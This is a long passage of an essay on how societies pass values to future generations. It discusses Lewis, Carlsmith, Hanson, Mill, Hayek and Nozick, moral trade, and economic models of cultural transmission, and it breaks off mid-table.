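Teachers have always shaped the young, but Lewis thinks they used to hand on a morality that they believed bound them too. He compares them to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and conditioners to poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. A Roman father who believes it is noble to die for one's country can honestly teach this to his son. If he doesn't believe it and teaches it only because patriotic sons are useful, Lewis calls that propaganda.

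Hanson's policy of sacred goals could fail this test, because an official might teach children to revere space settlement just to prevent a collapse, without revering it herself. A couple who founded a school to teach what they sincerely believe would pass.

Carlsmith thinks Lewis sees tyranny in too many places. Suppose you could create either Alice, who wants only paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy and beauty and would be very glad to exist. Carlsmith argues that choosing Bob doesn't enslave him, because his freedom consists in his own motives and reasoning, which are his no matter who wanted him to exist. It would be quite different to break into Alice's house while she slept and alter her brain to make her more like Bob. Most of our influence on future generations, he says, affects who will exist and doesn't alter anyone's mind against their will.

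If Carlsmith is right, a fund that helps tolerant couples afford a third child doesn't wrong that child. Taking a ten-year-old from an Amish family to turn her into a liberal is much closer to the break-in. The distinction is less clear for small children, who don't yet have settled values to respect. Carlsmith places them somewhere between a lump of clay and a finished agent, so parents and teachers can't avoid shaping them. Creating people with the values you want can also be tyrannical, as in his example of a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime.

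For people who already have values, Carlsmith thinks it matters whether they agreed to the encounter, understand what it may do to them, and are free to stay out of it. He is happy for others to try to convert him with thought experiments, but not by directly adjusting his brain. Being right doesn't excuse force either, since even Christians who are sure of their faith needn't endorse inquisitions. By these standards, a new school that parents can choose or ignore is acceptable. Paying poor families to leave their church is more doubtful, because a family that badly needs the money isn't entirely free to refuse, and compulsory boarding schools meet none of these standards.

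A tolerant society can still refuse to tolerate some things. Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that it may suppress movements that refuse to argue and teach their followers to answer with fists or pistols. He thought suppression unwise as long as argument and public opinion could keep such movements in check. Carlsmith reaches a similar view using the example of a Nazi who is about to kill five children. Your only weapon is a dart carrying a drug that would permanently make him kind. Carlsmith thinks you may fire it because the man is about to commit murder, not because his values differ from yours. You would have no right to fire it at a law-abiding neighbour who spends her days stacking boxes of paperclips in her back garden.

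On this principle, the teacher can't use force against an insular group merely because it raises its daughters to marry young and obey their husbands. She could use force if the group kept them in it by violence or threats. Many disputes would fall between these cases, such as whether keeping a girl from learning science is a family's choice or an injury to her.

Standing back isn't necessarily blameless either. If tolerant people refuse to influence future values, those values will come from chance, natural selection and the people who did not refuse. Carlsmith sees no reason to treat these influences as more legitimate in principle, though he accepts that leaving things to them can often be wise.

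*Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* proposes a middle course for people with great power over the future. They should protect the world from disaster, then leave the big questions to a healthy process that allows for moral growth. One commenter objected that no procedure is neutral. Many procedures would let values evolve, most of them are bad, and whoever picks a good one relies on their own values to do it. The commenter doesn't think this is a problem. That seems right, and it makes the charge of self-contradiction much weaker. A person who founds a culture on open inquiry does favour some values over others, but she contradicts herself only if the way she founds it stops her heirs from questioning her.

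### When the support ends

Even a culture that its founders set up fairly may not keep its share of the population without continued support. Suppose a culture starts out level with its rivals but would lose ground to them at 2% a year. A foundation adds 3 percentage points to its yearly growth, so it gains 1% a year instead. After a century it is 2.7 times the size of its rivals, or 73% of the population, and everyone considers the project a success. If the foundation then closes, the culture is level with its rivals again within 50 years, and after another 50 it has shrunk to about a quarter of the population.

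After 150 years, the culture still has half, whereas without the foundation's help it would have fallen below 5%. But the foundation has only gained time, and whether that was worth the money depends on what people did with it.

Baumann considers a similar worry about advocacy, that values may behave like an ecosystem that returns to equilibrium after a disturbance. He answers that new altruists could still do good by shaping pivotal events in the coming decades, even if the mix of values later reverts. A campaign's effect might also grow if the people it wins over persuade others, though he isn't sure whether to expect growth or decline. He cites democracy, feminism and anti-racism as evidence against a stable equilibrium, since they are large changes that advocates at least partly brought about. These cases are less reassuring to someone who shares Hanson's fears, because the subsidised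 culture in the example also succeeded for a century or two.

A better reply is that temporary support can carry a culture past a threshold, after which it no longer needs help. The philosopher William MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can blow into many shapes until it cools and sets. If he is right, support only has to last until society becomes rigid. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls this part of his argument contentious because it assumes that society is fairly plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to move from plasticity to rigidity. Someone who doubts the last assumption should expect to have to support the culture indefinitely.

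Size can create a threshold as well. A community of 500 families might lose 2% of them a year because its young people can't find partners or jobs inside it. Suppose that with 1,000 families they could, and the community would grow by 0.5% a year without help. If support again turns the 2% loss into a 1% gain, the community reaches 1,000 families after 70 years. If the foundation stopped after 50 years, the community would have about 820 families and would start shrinking again. It would have about 1,350 after a full century of support, and would keep growing once the support ended.

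Before paying for anything, founders should ask why their culture is at a disadvantage. A community can outgrow the problems of being small, but if the teacher's school loses pupils from the faith because it encourages them to doubt everything, a larger school will lose them at the same rate. Long subsidies can make matters worse, since leaders who depend on a donor may learn to please the donor rather than the parents.

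### Who would hold the power

A foundation that never closes has a different problem, because its founders won't always be there to run it. One reader of *Considerations for growing the pie* complained that the greatest winners work to take the largest slice while persuading everyone around them that virtue lies in making the pie bigger, and thought this closer to the rule than the exception. That is one person's experience, but the same comment offers two more concrete remedies, both of which set limits before there is much worth taking. Free software licences stop a project's leader from shutting out the people who wrote the code. Cooperatives stop a boss from getting rid of the early employees and keeping what they built.

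The acceptable risk of capture depends on how likely our values are to survive without help, which the first section called p₀. Suppose open inquiry has an 80% chance of lasting if we create a steering body and nobody captures it, but only a 5% chance if somebody does. A pessimist who puts p₀ at 30% should support the body unless the chance of capture is above two-thirds. Someone who puts p₀ at 60% should oppose it once that chance passes 27%. If the risk of capture is half a per cent a year, the cumulative chance passes 27% after about 62 years and two-thirds after about 220. People who agree about how easily institutions are captured could therefore disagree about whether to create one.

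Well-meaning people in charge could also do great harm. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in their morals 2,000 years ago, and concludes that no single modern society should lock in its own. *Considerations for growing the pie* warns against assuming that your friends would use power perfectly. It suggests thinking of them as peers who may keep disagreeing with you about important things, rather than as champions of truth and goodness.

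Carlsmith lists several ways to go wrong when choosing the values of people who don't exist yet. You might pick values you would reject on reflection, or misjudge what people with those values would do. The people you create might resent the values you gave them, and others, alive now or later, might object to your having created these people at all. He thinks our civilisation is nowhere near ready to make irreversible choices of this kind, and that the process for making them would have to be fair, inclusive and politically legitimate as well as wise.

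These objections apply mainly to choosing a single successor centrally. If a hundred small communities each had their own backers, as in Hanson's proposal for many more cults, anyone who captured one would control only that community. Hanson's futarchy is more vulnerable to capture because it would steer a whole civilisation towards an official measure of success, and whoever controlled the measure would control the direction.

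Founders could also set a date for their institution to close. That leaves less time for anyone to capture it, but it brings back the problem of dependence, since an institution that closes after 50 years may abandon a culture that needs its support for 70. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* instead predicts that people capable of guiding the world through a dangerous transition would be the kind to give up control afterwards, and cites the attitudes of AI safety researchers as an encouraging sign. Those researchers have never held power on that scale, so their attitudes are weak evidence of what they would do with it.

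### Bargains and arguments

Rivals who stand to lose from a fight can try to bargain instead. Tomasik cites the political scientist James Fearon's observation that two states with perfect information should always prefer a negotiated deal to war, because a deal that roughly reflects each side's chance of winning spares both the losses of fighting. Tomasik adds that such bargains inevitably favour the stronger side.

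The two factions from earlier show what he means. If B can spend only 5 units on promotion while A can still spend 20, an all-out contest leaves A with 105 and B with 70. A would rather fight than accept an equal truce at 100 each. But both gain if each spends 5 units less, leaving A with about 114 and B with about 71. They do better still if neither spends anything and B hands over 20 units, leaving A with 120 and B with 80. If Hanson's forecast is right, liberals would get better terms now than in 2200, when they may be the weaker side.

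Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) examines bargains that are possible because people disagree about morality. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for the deal. Either can end it at any time, and once a year they ask each other whether they are keeping to it.

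Even direct opponents can trade if they agree on something. In Ord's example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. They realise that their gifts would largely cancel out, so they give both sums to Oxfam instead. The trade still works if one of them planned to give ten times as much, since they can each redirect $1,000 and leave the rest alone. Even if each believes that their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, both should still agree to the trade as long as they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

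Secular and religious groups could make similar deals. The teacher's allies might stop campaigning against Haredi schools if the schools agreed to teach mathematics and science to girls. The allies might also promise to help defend the community's right to live apart if the community promised not to punish anyone who leaves. Where the two sides can't compromise on a single project, Ord suggests taking turns, tossing a coin or adding a side payment.

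Ord says the main practical obstacle is trust. Each side has to know that the other is keeping its word. Receipts and inspections help, as does a deposit that a neutral party holds and a side loses if it cheats. Each side must also believe that the other wouldn't have done the same thing without the trade. Paul may have been about to give up meat anyway, and a sect could threaten a policy it never meant to adopt, just to get something for dropping it. Contracts can't fix this, and Ord thinks the problem is smallest when the trade is short, perhaps a year, and the parties know each other's character.

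Deals about succession are hard to keep because they have to bind people who aren't born yet, and the side that grows stronger will be tempted to reopen them. A religious group that is a majority in 2200 may see no reason to honour a promise its elders made in 2030, when it was a struggling minority. It would be safer to trade things that both sides can deliver soon, such as a school building for a change in the curriculum, and to renew the bargain as they go.

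There are few examples of organised moral trade. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites such as Nader Trader let people in different states swap votes. A supporter of Al Gore in a safe state would vote for Ralph Nader in exchange for a Nader supporter in a swing state voting for Gore. The sites let thousands of people post offers. Several closed for fear of prosecution, but a federal appeals court later ruled the practice legal. In 2012 Repledge tried to match donations to the two main parties and send the matched money to charity. It went offline before making any trades, apparently because of unresolved questions about election law. Ord sees no legal barrier to a similar site for causes outside elections.

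Trade is also limited to delivering what the traders already want, and better institutions can't change that. Forethought thinks that a nearly ideal future would probably be hard to reach, and that we would be unlikely to get there if nobody was motivated to promote what is good overall. If hardly anyone in 2300 cares about open inquiry, there will be almost nobody to bargain for it. Advocates therefore have to keep persuading people that it matters, and they still have to decide how to do that.

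Advocates could share their arguments without pushing their conclusions. A reader of Baumann's essay suggested that instead of writing "Why you should care about s-risks" (risks of suffering on a vast scale), an advocate could write "Arguments for and against caring about s-risks" and end by asking what the article had missed. Readers would trust it more, and the advocate might learn something. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* argues that a slower and more reflective world improves the prospects of every set of values. An AI arms race, by contrast, pressures developers to build whatever can win, even if it is much worse than what they would ideally want.

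A community that keeps its members partly by discouraging certain questions, though, could lose some of them if an even-handed pamphlet encourages reflection, and its elders may see the pamphlet as another kind of steering. They would have a point, but Carlsmith's standards allow this kind, since anyone can stop reading a pamphlet. The reader who proposed the balanced article also saw that it wouldn't suit everyone, and wrote that it was no way for a black person in the nineteenth century to fight racism. The teacher may be content to set out both sides of most questions for her pupils, but a girl whose family plans to take her out of school at fourteen needs more help from her than that.

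## The case for letting values compete on their merits

A society could also let cultures compete instead of choosing its heirs. People who favour this expect good values to do well, and they like that nobody has to pick the winner. A value may win by persuasion, because people who know the alternatives find it convincing, or by attraction, because its holders live well and others want to join them. But it may also win by strength, because it makes its holders numerous, rich or hard to defeat.

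Imagine a port city and the farming valleys behind it, each with 100,000 people. City couples have so few children that each generation is 60% the size of the last. The valleys double every generation, but a tenth of their young people move to the city, and nobody moves the other way. A generation later, the city has 80,000 people and the valleys have 180,000. Within five generations, the city's share settles at about a seventh of the total population. The valleys then win on strength, with six times as many people, even though the city wins on attraction because everybody who switches goes there.

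Persuasion could give a different answer, because it can change single values as well as whole cultures. People who had lived in both places might agree that the city is right to educate its girls and that the valleys take better care of the old. Many of them might still stay in the city because the jobs are there.

Caplan and Hanson disagree about whether Western culture is winning partly because "winning" is ambiguous. Both could be right if Western culture wins on attraction but loses on strength. Anyone who says that good values will win has to say which contest they mean, because we may learn little about the others from evidence about one.

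### Mill and Hayek on not knowing best

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill began from the fact that people make mistakes. He thought most of their truths were half-truths, and that they needed to compare opposing opinions to find the rest. For the same reasons, he thought people should be free to try "different experiments of living", as long as they don't harm others, so that everyone can see how each way of life works in practice. He expected only a few people to come up with anything better than existing customs, but he thought society would stagnate without them.

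Mill treated custom as evidence of what people have learned from experience. If a village has always married late, its people may have learned something about marriage. But their experience may have been narrow, they may have misread it, or the custom may not suit a particular villager. Someone who follows a custom merely because it is the custom also gets no practice in judging for herself, and Mill thought that judgement, like a muscle, grows stronger only with use.

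His main historical example was Europe, whose classes and nations had followed many different paths. Each would gladly have forced the others onto its own path but rarely succeeded for long, and in time each accepted good things the others had found. He contrasted Europe with a China that had supposedly stood still for thousands of years. That is a caricature, since China invented paper money, so the comparison proves little. The European example is more useful because it describes rivals who learned from each other after failing to win by force.

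Mill feared that this variety was disappearing, because English people increasingly read the same things, went to the same places and shared the same hopes. He also noticed that a uniform society can go on changing as long as everybody changes together, as with fashions in dress. Hanson describes a single world culture drifting in much the same way, though he worries about whether it will last, whereas Mill worried about what uniformity does to people's characters.

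The economist Friedrich Hayek trusted deliberate judgement less than Mill did. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he argued that people rely on many rules whose usefulness they can't explain, because nobody designed them. Suppose a village leaves its fields unplanted every seventh year because a god demands it. Its soil may be better than its neighbours' even if nobody there knows why. The village prospers, others copy it, and the custom spreads. A reformer who abolished every rule that people couldn't justify would abolish this one too.

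Hayek wanted customs to be able to change, so he preferred rules that most people keep voluntarily and that a few can break if they are willing to face disapproval. Different rules can then exist side by side, and people can find out which work better. If a law imposes one rule on everybody, nobody can see how people would manage without it. Hanson makes the same complaint about the ban on selling kidneys.

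The selection Hayek describes depends largely on strength. A custom can spread because it enriches the soil or because it makes young men willing to die in raids on the next village. His argument gives us a reason to be careful about discarding old rules, but little reason to think those rules are just.

### Nozick's filter

The philosopher Robert Nozick based his case on a society's ability to attract members. In Part III of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asks each reader to imagine a world to live in, with any people they like. Everyone in that world may leave for one they imagine themselves. A reader who makes himself king and exploits his subjects will soon lose them all, because they can move together to the same world without him. A world is stable if none of its members can imagine another lasting world they would rather live in, so no group inside it could do better by leaving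 together.

Nozick argues that people in stable worlds would also receive what their presence is worth to the others, unless everyone in a world agreed to share things differently. Suppose a carpenter would be worth 10 to any of several communities. If one offers her 6, another can offer 7 and still gain, so competing offers rise towards 10. This assumes she has as many communities to choose from as she likes, whereas a real carpenter may have only two and may not be able to afford the journey to either.

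The real-world version, which Nozick calls a framework for utopia, consists of many communities that people can found, join if the members accept them, and leave. A community may be strict with its own members and even ban books or private property. In a chapter of Royer and Matei (2023), *Open Society Unresolved*, the philosopher Avery Fox White says that one community might be a Marxist utopia, another nearly anarchic, and another a liberal social democracy.

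Nozick contrasts two ways of finding a good society. With a design device, planners work out what the best society would be like and then build it. With a filter device, people start with many possibilities and eliminate those that fail. Nozick thinks human beings are too complicated for the first method. He asks us to imagine cavemen planning the best possible society for all time, and asks whether our own plans would deserve any more confidence. Filtering takes less knowledge, because people can often recognise a failure without being able to describe a success, as when a family eats every meal with its neighbours for a year and decides to stop.

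In Nozick's framework, people filter communities by leaving them. Communities that lose too many members close or change, and people elsewhere imitate the ones that flourish. As communities improve, their members become harder to please, which raises the standard again. Because people keep records, they can also revive an idea that an earlier generation rejected, whereas biological evolution can't easily bring back a lost mutation when conditions change. If fair trials disappeared in 2200, somebody in 2400 could read about them and try to bring them back, unless rulers like those Hanson imagines had destroyed the records.

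Somebody still has to design each community. White compares this to the car industry, where engineers design new models and buyers decide which ones survive. But White also points out that the American government required seat belts before most buyers wanted them. Buyers don't learn much about seat belts from ordinary driving. Similarly, families choosing a community may overlook a fault that takes three generations to cause harm, which is the kind Hanson worries about most.

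### The rules of a fair contest

People can filter out bad communities only if they are free to leave them. Nozick admits that this freedom raises hard questions. A doctor may want to leave a community that paid for her training because she agreed to practise there, a father may want to leave without his children, or a thief may want to leave before his trial. Nozick also notes that it is harsher to tell someone "leave if you don't like it" than "don't join if you don't like it". A woman who has lived somewhere for thirty years has friends there and has helped to build it. If the community then changes its rules, a contract she signed on joining could oblige it to pay her compensation, which she could use to leave, but people born there have signed no such contract.

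A fair contest also rules out conquest. Nozick distinguishes people who only want their own community to exist from missionaries, who hope to persuade everybody to join, and imperialists, who would force them to. His framework accommodates everybody except the imperialists. White thinks that even imperialists should accept it if they are sane, because the twentieth century's attempts to impose a utopia failed. That argument is too hasty, because Christianity and Islam both spread partly by conquest and have lasted well over a thousand years.

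People also need information. Nozick's imaginary travellers can think up any alternative, but real people have to find out what other communities are like, and some leaders will try to stop them. A contest of attraction requires people to know how others live, and a contest of persuasion requires them to hear the others' reasons too. An Amish teenager who sees San Francisco only in television dramas, or a San Franciscan who sees the Amish only from a tour bus, learns something about how the others live but almost nothing about their reasons.

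Children are the hardest case, because they haven't chosen where to live. Nozick says they must somehow learn what alternatives exist, even though their elders may badly want to keep them from hearing about a sexually free community a hundred miles away. He doesn't say how to settle this conflict.

In his own thought experiment, nobody may imagine a world whose inhabitants want above all to live in it or to obey a particular master. Such people would stay even as slaves and think they had found the best of all worlds. But real communities do try to raise children who will want above all to stay. If a community succeeded completely, nobody would ever leave, and we couldn't conclude from this that it was a good place to live.

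Nozick would even allow adults to sign away their own freedom. If they all did, he says, the framework would stop working until the next generation came of age. It could then restart only if those children had grown up able to choose. A minimum rule might require enough schooling for a child to earn a living elsewhere, and forbid binding marriages or vows before adulthood. A girl whose family wants to take her out of school at fourteen could then have to stay for several more years.

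### Are the rules a kind of steering?

These rules would affect which cultures grow. If each couple in a group raises four children and 15% of the children leave, the group grows by 70% in a generation. If longer schooling and easier exit raise that figure to 50%, the group stops growing. A government that extended schooling in order to shrink the group would be steering. Another government might pass the same law for the children's sake, without caring whether the group grew. The elders would lose as many young people either way, and they would have little reason to believe what the government said about its motives.

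Even so, choosing a rule differs from choosing a winner. The government only has to think that people should be able to leave in order to protect exit, whereas it would need to know which culture was best to choose a winner wisely. The group can also respond by giving its daughters better reasons to stay, and may start growing again without giving up its faith. If the government had subsidised a rival culture instead, treating daughters better would not have ended the subsidy.

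The distinction between setting rules and choosing a winner is a matter of degree, because a rule can be so specific that only one culture can satisfy it. A law that made every child take weekly lessons in doubting religion until eighteen would nearly decide which culture wins. One check is whether the rule's supporters would accept it when it worked against them. If secular parents want Amish children to hear about city life, they should let their own children hear about Amish life from someone who believes in it. Another check is whether a group could obey the rule and keep its beliefs, changing only how it retains members. A rule protecting the right to leave would fail this check for a group that believes leaving is a crime, and liberals should admit that they are rejecting that belief.

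Nozick didn't claim complete neutrality. He thought a framework that stayed voluntary forever would still limit how people could live, as older utopias did, but so generally that enormous variety would remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that in later work he divided ethics into layers and held that a society may enforce only the "ethics of respect", which consists of rights against interference. Even that layer is a moral commitment, and schooling children against their parents' wishes may require a stronger one.

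Enforcing a fair contest is therefore best seen as trying to choose the regime but not the culture. A drawback of this regime, as White notes, is that national majorities would have little left to decide, since each community would make its own rules on matters such as immigration and public religion. White suggests that people might govern themselves better in smaller units, but somebody who wants national democracy to survive would still have given up part of it to protect her other values.

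### When the better way of life loses

Unequal resources can spoil the competition between values even if everyone obeys the rules. In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, a paper on how Nozick's framework might work in a world with advanced AI, Ramsahoye (2026) points out that existing states own most of the world's land, so people who want to found a new society have almost nowhere to put it. Ramsahoye thinks charter cities, which operate under special laws, are the nearest thing we have to a right to found one. White doubts that people could use their rights to leave and to found communities without help from the state, and suggests something like a basic income. This would require a larger state than Nozick's minimal one, which only protects people's rights.

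Size is an advantage as well. Nozick mentions a case in which the total benefit a community produces grows with the square of its membership. If members share it equally, each gets a benefit proportional to the community's size, so people keep leaving smaller communities for larger ones. Suppose a small culture has a way of life twice as good as a large one's. The small culture has 1,000 members and gives each 2,000 units of benefit, while the large one has 10,000 members and gives each 10,000. Everybody would be better off if they all adopted the small culture's ways, since all 11,000 people would then get 22,000 units each, but anyone who switched alone would lose most of their benefit.

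This makes the number of people who join liberal societies weaker evidence of the quality of liberal values. The example fits well with Hanson's claim that people who leave insular groups join the liberal world partly because it is large. Liberals can reply that families don't have to move one at a time. A thousand people could each promise to join a new town if the other 999 did. People can also share the things that benefit most from size, such as a language and a market, while living differently at home.

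Manipulation is a greater threat to persuasion. Ramsahoye fears that AI systems could tailor propaganda to each person's psychological weaknesses, or shift people's opinions so gradually that they mistook the new opinions for their own. Liberals usually respond to propaganda with more argument, since rivals can expose a lie that everyone has heard. This works less well if a million people each receive a different message in private, because critics never see most of the messages. Keeping the contest fair might require making campaigners publish what they send, as well as leaving their opponents free to reply.

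People also copy those with prestige. Mill complained that his contemporaries didn't ask what would suit them, but what people of their own station usually did or, worse, what people of a higher station did. Copying the successful can make sense, but a poor country that copies a rich one's factories might also copy its late marriages. If Hanson is right that other countries adopted liberal institutions largely because liberal countries were winning, some of liberalism's past success is weak evidence of its merit.

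The fact that people join a culture doesn't prove that they live well in it, either. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* suggests that loneliness, drug addiction and mental illness, like falling birth rates, may be signs that modern culture is badly adapted. The link is speculative, but a culture could in principle attract many people and make them lonely. Liberals would do better to count the people who stay after trying both ways of life than to count everyone who joins. That comparison is fair only if people can return to the culture they left, and many strict groups make it hard to return except on the group's terms.

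Some groups make leaving very hard without using force. A young man who leaves may lose his home and his job in the same week, and his mother may refuse to speak to him. Liberals can't force her to without contradicting their own principles, because freedom of association includes the freedom to end a relationship. They can make sure that he has somewhere to sleep, some money and a qualification that employers outside the group recognise. This makes leaving easier, but he could still lose his mother, and some people will stay in a bad community just to avoid that kind of loss.

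The strongest liberal reply is that planners face most of these problems too. Officials choosing a successor culture can also fall for propaganda or follow fashion, and somebody may capture their office. Their mistakes would affect everyone at once, while a family that joins the wrong community can move. This is a good argument against a single plan, but a weaker one against many small communities that each try to shape their own heirs, an arrangement that Nozick's framework permits and depends on.

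### A world of insular cultures

If competition seems to be producing one world culture, we could try to restore variety by keeping cultures apart. In *3 Levels of Culture Fixes*, Hanson considers splitting the world into at least dozens of diverse, insular cultures. People would travel and talk across borders far less than now but keep trading goods. He suggests people might focus their efforts on this idea and on more capitalism.

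Under this plan, a bad norm would be less likely to spread everywhere before its effects became clear. But a few dozen cultures aren't many to learn from. If one culture in ten collapsed each century, five out of 50 would fail, and survivors would struggle to tell which of the failed cultures' many customs was to blame. With 200,000 peasant cultures like those of 1700, 20,000 would fail, and a fatal custom would be much easier to identify.

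The split would also change the kind of merit that cultures compete on. With little contact or travel between cultures, people would have few chances to be persuaded by outsiders or to join them, so cultures would compete mostly on strength. A cruel culture that fed its people and raised many children could outlast a kind one, and its unhappy members would have nowhere to go. The nations of Mill's Europe, by contrast, kept enough contact to learn from each other.

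Trade would be hard to separate from the rest of life. Mill listed commerce among the forces making people more alike. Merchants need to understand their customers, and a country that exports films also exports its ideas about marriage. A government could ban the films and import only tractors, but machines can also change how people live, which is why the Amish avoid some technology.

A more divided world might also be worse at dealing with shared dangers. One reader told Hanson that preventing new technologies from causing extinction requires global cooperation, which seems to conflict with splitting the world into insular units. Hanson answered that he considers global coordination less important than many other issues. People who fear an engineered plague more than cultural drift will disagree.

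Perhaps the most serious objection is that many people don't want to live in insular cultures. They like to travel, marry foreigners and read foreign news, and a government that wanted insularity would have to stop them. That would be steering on a huge scale and would violate the rules on exit and information that made the contest fair. A community whose members choose isolation and remain free to leave is much easier to defend, but free choice alone may not produce enough of these communities to restore the variety Hanson wants.

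### Takeover or enclosure

Ramsahoye sorts possible futures by two measures. "Cultural integrity" is how well cultures keep their identity as newcomers arrive and children grow up. "Membrane permeability" is how easily people and ideas cross the borders between them.

| | Borders hard to cross | Borders easy to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Cultures keep their identity | Enclosure: closed societies that people can't leave | Nozick's framework: distinct cultures with free movement |
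| Cultures lose their identity | Collapse: stagnation, with no outside influence to end it | Takeover: one culture replaces all the others |

Ramsahoye prefers the top-right corner and places today's world somewhere in the middle, with rival cultures competing and sometimes fighting. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one part of the paper, explains why the preferred corner is hard to reach. A community can keep an expanding culture from taking it over by closing its borders and filtering what its members hear, but this also traps dissidents and prevents the community from learning from outsiders. Opening the borders frees the dissidents but lets the expanding culture back in.

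A closed world can come about even if nobody wants one. If one country's propaganda improves, its neighbours may need stronger filters to survive, and their neighbours may follow. Aggarwal thinks a safe middle ground exists only if communities can defend themselves selectively, and that whether they can is an open question.

It might help to let communities refuse newcomers but not imprison members, as Nozick proposes. A community of 5,000 could admit twenty people a year and ban outside advertising, so that settlers couldn't overwhelm it, while still letting anyone leave. But members can't make much use of their right to leave unless they hear about the cultures their elders fear.

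A community could limit that exposure to certain times. It might pay for every eighteen-year-old to spend a year elsewhere and guarantee them a place if they came back. They would see another way of life without facing a lifetime of outside persuasion. Eighteen years of upbringing would still influence them much more than one year away, so this would be only roughly fair. And if most of them never came back, the community would die out even though nobody had attacked it.

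Whether that would count as a takeover depends on what we think the contest is for. Nozick would accept a world with one kind of community if everybody had freely chosen it. Mill welcomed unity of opinion only when it came from the fullest and freest comparison of opposing views, and thought people were far from ready for that. Ramsahoye would count even a single utopia that everybody wanted as a failure, because people would miss other valuable ways of life. He also calls it a moral catastrophe, though a lesser one, if differences last forever and nobody weeds out the worse cultures. He wants something between the two, but leaves the details open.

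AI could make enclosure far more complete. Ramsahoye imagines systems checking every message that crosses a border, and states designing their members' minds so that they never want to leave. Nozick had to forbid such design in his thought experiment. A right to leave would protect nobody in such a state, so to keep the contest fair, an outside body would have to examine how the state had formed its members' wishes.

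Ramsahoye would give outsiders considerable power. He wants a democratic world federation to protect movement between cultures, and he allows non-violent intervention against regimes that trap their members. He also wants to contain cultures with universalist or expansionist ambitions, and he thinks other cultures would have to exclude or even eliminate them if the tools for spreading ideas became stronger than the defences against them. A federation able to do this would be an obvious target for capture, and its officials would have to decide which ambitions were dangerous.

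Many kinds of people are universalists, including a missionary who hopes to convert the whole world by preaching and a liberal who thinks every girl, wherever she is born, should be free to leave home and study. Nozick's framework allows the missionary to preach. Rules against force, fraud and barring exit would leave both of them free to persuade people, but a rule against universal ambitions would stop them both. It would also stop the teacher if she hoped that schools everywhere would encourage children to ask questions.

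## Whether values can be passed on deliberately, and what happens when states try

Suppose nobody stops the teacher, and schools start encouraging children to ask questions. Her values will last only if those children grow up and raise their own children to ask questions. Economists have modeled how this might happen, and governments have tested parts of the model on their own populations, usually without meaning to.

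### Families and everybody else

In *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, Bisin and Verdier (2001) imagine a society where each family has one parent and one child, and everyone has one of two traits. A parent tries to pass on their own trait and succeeds with probability d. If the parent fails, the child copies an adult picked at random from the whole society.

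Suppose there are 1,000 families with one child each, and 100 of them value open inquiry. Parents who value inquiry pass it on half the time, and the other parents pass on their own outlook 30% of the time. The remaining children copy somebody at random, so a tenth of them pick up inquiry. The 100 inquiring families then produce 55 inquirers, 50 who learned it from their parents and five who copied somebody else. In the other 900 families, 630 children copy somebody at random, and 63 of them become inquirers. The next generation therefore has 118 inquirers, more than half of them from families that didn't value inquiry.

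If q is the share of people with a trait, d1 their success rate and d2 everyone else's, the share changes by q(1 − q)(d1 − d2) each generation. Here the change is 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.018, so the share rises from 0.10 to 0.118. If the success rates never changed, inquirers would become a majority in the twelfth generation, after about 300 years, and eventually almost everyone would be one. Whenever the two success rates are fixed and differ, even slightly, almost everyone eventually ends up with the same trait.

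Real parents adjust how much effort they put into passing on their traits. Bisin and Verdier assume that parents have "imperfect empathy", meaning that they love their children but judge their children's lives by their own tastes. A devout mother may know that her son is happy as an atheist and still wish he went to church. Passing on her faith takes time and money, since she may have to move to the right neighbourhood or pay for the right school. Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on how likely her son is to pick up her faith anyway. He will probably adopt it without her help if 90% of adults share it, but if only 10% do, whether he adopts it depends almost entirely on her.

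This is why minority parents may try harder. *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission* (Bisin and Verdier, 2023) gives a formula for the case where the burden of effort rises with its square. The parent's best success rate is then (1 − q) × V, where q is the share of the population with the parent's trait and V is how much the parent minds the child taking up the other trait. Because parents try harder when their group is small, small groups grow and large ones shrink until the society settles at a mixture. The trait's final share is V1/(V1 + V2), where V1 is V for parents who hold the trait and V2 is V for the others. The starting share makes no difference, as long as both groups exist.

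That result puts tolerant people at a disadvantage. Parents who value open inquiry may be fairly relaxed about a child who thinks it over and joins a strict church, while parents in that church may be heartbroken by a child who leaves. If V is 0.2 for the inquirers and 0.6 for the church, inquirers settle at a quarter of the population. A campaign could raise them to half, but their share would fall to about 36% within four generations of the campaign ending. The teacher could try to make inquiring parents mind more, but parents who can't bear their children to disagree with them are poorly suited to sustaining a culture of inquiry.

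Her plan has another weakness in this model. Bisin and Verdier describe work by Wu and Zhang on a society with two extremes and a moderate group between them. If people at each extreme mind a child's move to the opposite extreme at least twice as much as a move to the centre, the moderates die out, because the extremists have more to fear and so work harder to pass on their values. A community devout enough to raise six children per couple and open enough to question its faith would be a moderate group, between secular and strictly Orthodox life.

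The model leaves out most of what liberals rely on, because children in it copy at random and a culture can't gain anything by being attractive. Its formula for effort also treats parents and society as substitutes, but they can be complements. Welsh-speaking parents, for example, find it easier to pass on Welsh when the shops and the school use it too. In that case parents try harder as their trait spreads, which pushes society towards uniformity instead of a mixture.

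### When outsiders join in

If parents and society are substitutes, a school that promotes a trait gives families who already have it a reason to do less to pass it on. To extend the model slightly, suppose 10% of people are inquirers and V is 0.5 for every parent. When a parent fails to pass on their own trait, a school campaign raises the child's chance of taking up inquiry from 10% to 50%. Inquiring parents then try less hard, and their success rate falls from 45% to 25%. Other parents try harder because their children are now more likely to become inquirers, and their success rate rises from 5% to 25%.

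| | Inquirers' children who become inquirers | Other children who become inquirers | Inquirers in the next generation |
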